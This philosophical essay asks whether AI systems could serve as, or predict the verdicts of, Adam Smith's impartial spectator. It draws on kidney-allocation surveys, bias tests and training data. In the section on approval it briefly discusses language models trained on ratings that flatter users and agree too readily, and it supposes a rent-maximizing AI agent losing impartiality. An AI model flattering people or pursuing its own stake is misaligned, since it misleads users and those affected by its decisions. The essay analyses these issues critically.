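
*The heart of an AI*, a philosophical article, argues that without a moral emotion such as sympathy, machines cannot properly grasp particular situations or respond to them ethically. This argument is stronger against the claim that a machine could be the spectator than against the claim that it could report what the spectator would feel. The Tylenol test suggests that a model can grasp at least some of what matters in a situation, whether or not it sympathizes.

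In the proposal closest to Smith's, *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator*, Tomczak (2023) suggests that people consult an AI system as well as the spectator they imagine. Tomczak is responding to three criticisms of Smith: that the spectator shares his society's biases, that we have no clear procedure for consulting him, and that we can't tell in advance whether his advice is justified. An imagined spectator can't know more than the person imagining him, but an AI system could learn from many societies, and its users could ask it questions.

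Tomczak calls his system "one more layer, albeit a dispassionate one," of moral assessment. "Dispassionate" suits a system that reports the spectator's feelings, but not one that is the spectator, because Smith's spectator feels a good deal. Tomczak says that an impartial spectator has to understand emotions, and that simple machine-learning models are not enough for this. He also imagines a decision-making AI that would consult a set of internal artificial spectators, each responsible for one kind of ethical problem.

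Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, describe a more detailed method, using kidney transplants as their test case. A surgeon told them about being called at 3 a.m. after a donor had died in a car crash. He had a few minutes to decide which of his patients would get the kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read their charts and presumably liked some of them more than others. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want a program to tell a surgeon like this what he himself would decide if he were informed, clear-headed and unbiased.

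The researchers begin by asking the public and medical staff which features of patients should and shouldn't affect who gets a kidney. They clarify the answers, add features that ethicists have proposed and test the list on new participants. In early surveys, almost everyone agreed that urgency, time on the waiting list and the chance of success should count, and the vast majority thought that race, religion and wealth should not. Participants disagreed about whether criminal records and the number of dependents should count.

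Participants then choose between imaginary patients whose features conflict, such as one who has waited longer and one who has three children. Participants can also toss a coin, which helps show which differences they consider significant. A program learns to predict each participant's choices, and the researchers correct its predictions.

To correct for ignorance, the researchers vary how much information participants receive. Suppose 70 out of 100 people choose the younger of two patients to receive a kidney, but only 40 out of a similar 100 do so when they also learn that the older patient is much more likely to survive the operation. The researchers can use this difference to predict how the first group would have chosen with the extra information.

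To detect confusion, researchers can describe each patient by three, six or nine features and see whether a participant weighs the same feature differently when more features are listed. To reduce bias, they hide features such as race. Because a postcode can reveal race indirectly, they also check whether black and white patients who are otherwise alike still have different chances of getting a kidney.

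Their judge is informed, rational and impartial, and owes more to Firth than to Smith. They count intense anger, fear and disgust among the sources of error. But researchers could adapt the method to Smith's spectator by asking people with no stake in a case how strongly they resent what somebody did, and measuring how their answers change as they learn more.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg treat the program's predictions only as evidence of what is right. They don't assume that an ideal observer's judgments *make* anything right, and they want the surgeon to keep making the decision.

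Rawls asks people to choose principles of justice as if they didn't know who they would be. Neuman (2026) points out in *Justice After Identity* that a rich person who tries this has still lived a rich person's life. A language model has no class, nationality or childhood, but it has learned from the writing of people in many positions. Neuman suggests that a model might approach impartiality by accumulating identities rather than removing them, as Rawls did, and he calls this a "view from everywhere". He proposes this as a hypothesis to test, but reports no results, although the abstract promises data.

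### Impartial or merely average

A record of many people's sentiments includes those of people with something at stake. Suppose equal numbers of landlords and tenants post on a forum about evictions. The landlords think a bereaved tenant's anger should be 2 out of 10, and the tenants think it should be 8, so the average across people is 5. If each landlord posts four times as often as each tenant, the average across posts is 3.2. We could restore the 5 by giving each person equal weight, but 5 would be the impartial answer only if landlords underestimated the proper anger by as much as tenants overestimated it, and we can't tell from the posts whether they do.

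Neuman warns that a model's training text gives some people's views more weight than others'. Affluent, educated people write more of it, English has a privileged place in it, and outsiders often write its descriptions of marginalized groups. A minority view with a strong intellectual tradition may also influence a model more than a common view that few people have argued for. A model may sound impartial only because it averages these views, repeats the norms of professional people, or was rewarded in later training for talking about fairness and inclusion.

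He proposes experiments to distinguish these possibilities. A researcher could first describe the incomes, health and risks of three invented groups, the Orins, Belans and Taves, and then attach familiar labels to the same facts. If the model's decision changed, it would be responding to the labels. Another experiment would make a historically dominant group the poorest, to see whether the model helps whoever is worst off.

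These are good tests of whether a model favours particular groups. But a model that always sided with the creditor would give the same answer whatever the labels, and so would one that had learned the average opinion about debt. Neuman expects a Rawlsian model to protect the worst off as well, but impartiality alone doesn't require this, because Harsanyi's impartial chooser maximizes average well-being.

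The kidney method is less vulnerable to this problem because it removes some biases before it combines people's answers, but these are chiefly biases that the participants recognize. In a slaveholding society, most participants might say that a patient's being a slave *should* count against him, and the program would then treat this as morally relevant. Learning more about slaves' lives might change some people's minds, but the method doesn't guarantee it. The researchers could overrule the participants, but then the result would depend on the researchers' moral judgment.

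Tomczak proposes using data from a wider range of societies. He says a system that has data only from its user's society cannot be a meaningful impartial spectator, and its advice may strengthen the prejudices it has learned. Wider data would help with this problem but would also contain more conflicting sentiments, and Tomczak asks how the system would select which circumstances to draw on.

People who imagine Smith's spectator discount the feelings of anyone who is misinformed or has something at stake. Konow's advice to consult many third parties is similar, since it relies on the average opinion of people who aren't involved. A language model could try to do this by giving less weight to people with a stake. That would be fairly easy with a post that begins "My tenant owes me three months' rent", but harder with an editorial whose author owns six flats and doesn't say so.

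### A system that nobody judges

Smith thought that a person who grew up alone could not judge his own conduct. He would pay attention to whatever pleased or hurt him and hardly think about the pleasure or pain itself. Among other people, he would learn that they like some of his passions and are disgusted by others, and he would begin to have feelings about his feelings. The landlord, for example, may be ashamed of having enjoyed her tenant's humiliation. Cosmos Institute's *The Artificial Spectator* similarly holds that the impartial spectator emerges from our relations with other people.

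A language model's position differs somewhat from that of someone who grew up alone. The newspaper article *What if AI didn’t want to destroy us* (Il Foglio, 2026) suggests that language models learn through experience, as Smith's spectator does. People also judge models during training, when developers have them rate a model's answers and then adjust the model to produce more of the kind the raters prefer.

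Smith's spectator depends on a wish to deserve approval, not just to get it. Smith wrote that the desire for approval alone "could only have made" a person "wish to appear to be fit for society". Training on people's ratings rewards whatever the raters like, including answers they would like less if they knew more. So we might expect it to produce models that resemble the vain people Smith describes, who enjoy praise they know they haven't earned. The tendency of models to agree too readily with users fits this expectation.

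Other evidence seems to point the other way. When a user told a version of Sonnet 4.5 from before its later training that it was basically perfect, it said it was flattered. The finished model said the praise wasn't accurate and made it a bit uncomfortable. Smith thought undeserved praise should mortify us more than blame, so he would expect someone who wanted to be praiseworthy to respond as the finished model did. But a model simply trained to be modest would also respond this way, so the answer alone doesn't show that Sonnet 4.5 wants to deserve praise.

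This difficulty matters much less for a system that only reports what a spectator would feel. The participants in the kidney surveys and the people who wrote the models' training text all grew up among people who judged them. A system can learn from their answers and writing how spectators react without having a spectator of its own.

The reports will be least reliable about people who have written little. Neuman points out that a model asked to speak as a poor woman doesn't become "vulnerable to eviction". It might copy the way poor women write, or match their average answers to a survey, without weighing risks and losses as they do. A human bystander can also misunderstand a tenant, but the tenant can correct him. Neuman thinks the people a decision affects must likewise be able to correct a model, and that a government can't meet its duty to consult a community by asking a model what the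 community would say.

He also suggests that models may seem impartial partly because they have nothing at stake. This could change if they became agents with long-term goals. A program that managed flats for a company and aimed to collect as much rent as possible would be more like the landlord's creditor than a disinterested bystander.

The landlord may also get less practice at imagining an impartial spectator for herself if she can always ask a program for such reports. Cosmos Institute takes Smith to show that nobody else can do our moral work for us. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call a similar worry about losing moral skills overblown, but give little argument for this. Tomczak wants the system to complement a person's own spectator, which would reduce the danger if people used it that way.

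### Checking the report

Researchers can check some of what a reporting system does, although they can't observe an ideal spectator, as they can Kawall's bat, to see whether a prediction was correct. In the kidney study, they can withhold some of the surgeon's choices from the program and see whether it predicts them. They could also have it predict what he would say after a night's sleep and an hour with the charts, then ask him once he has had both.

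If many such predictions came true, that would be good evidence for the corrections. But nobody can give the surgeon all the relevant information or free him from every bias, so the more the program idealizes him, the harder its predictions are to check.

Researchers may also find it hard to tell a mistake from good judgment. Many people think having five children is a reason to give a patient a kidney, but not if the patient has abused them. A participant who stops counting children in a patient's favor after learning more about the patients may be confused by the extra details or may have noticed one that matters. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg recognize this difficulty and say they haven't tested all their proposed corrections. They hope people will come to trust such programs as drivers trust GPS, but drivers, unlike users of these programs, eventually find out whether the directions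 were right.

Neuman suggests giving the same dilemmas to models and to people from different backgrounds, and comparing their reasons and disagreements as well as their average answers. This would show how well a model reproduces human judgment, but not how closely it matches an ideal spectator's judgment. A model whose answers match people's may reproduce their prejudices, and one whose answers differ may be fairer or wrong.

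Tomczak concedes that even if a system could explain its answers, we might be unable to tell whether its judgment or our own spectator's was better justified. This is a serious problem if the system gives only a verdict. But the system can also identify what the spectator would respond to, and the user can then check whether that is true, whether she had overlooked it, and whether thinking about it changes how she feels. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg similarly recommend that if the program's verdict differs from the surgeon's, he treat this as a reason to think again and perhaps consult the ethics committee.

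Suppose the landlord describes the eviction to a language model, and it answers that the tenant's anger should be 4 out of 10. If the model is supposed to be the spectator, she needs to know that it felt some of the tenant's anger and some of her own dread of losing the building. She also needs a reason to accept its sentiments as the standard, when a differently trained model might have answered 7. If the model is only predicting how angry an informed bystander with nothing at stake would be, she needs neither, and its answer could be right even if it feels nothing. She can ask what the prediction is based on, check whether it changes when she changes the names and the order of the facts, and find out whether strangers become less willing to evict the tenant when they hear about his child. If the model mentions something she hadn't thought of, such as that he would lose the rooms his child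 lived in, she can then imagine it for herself.
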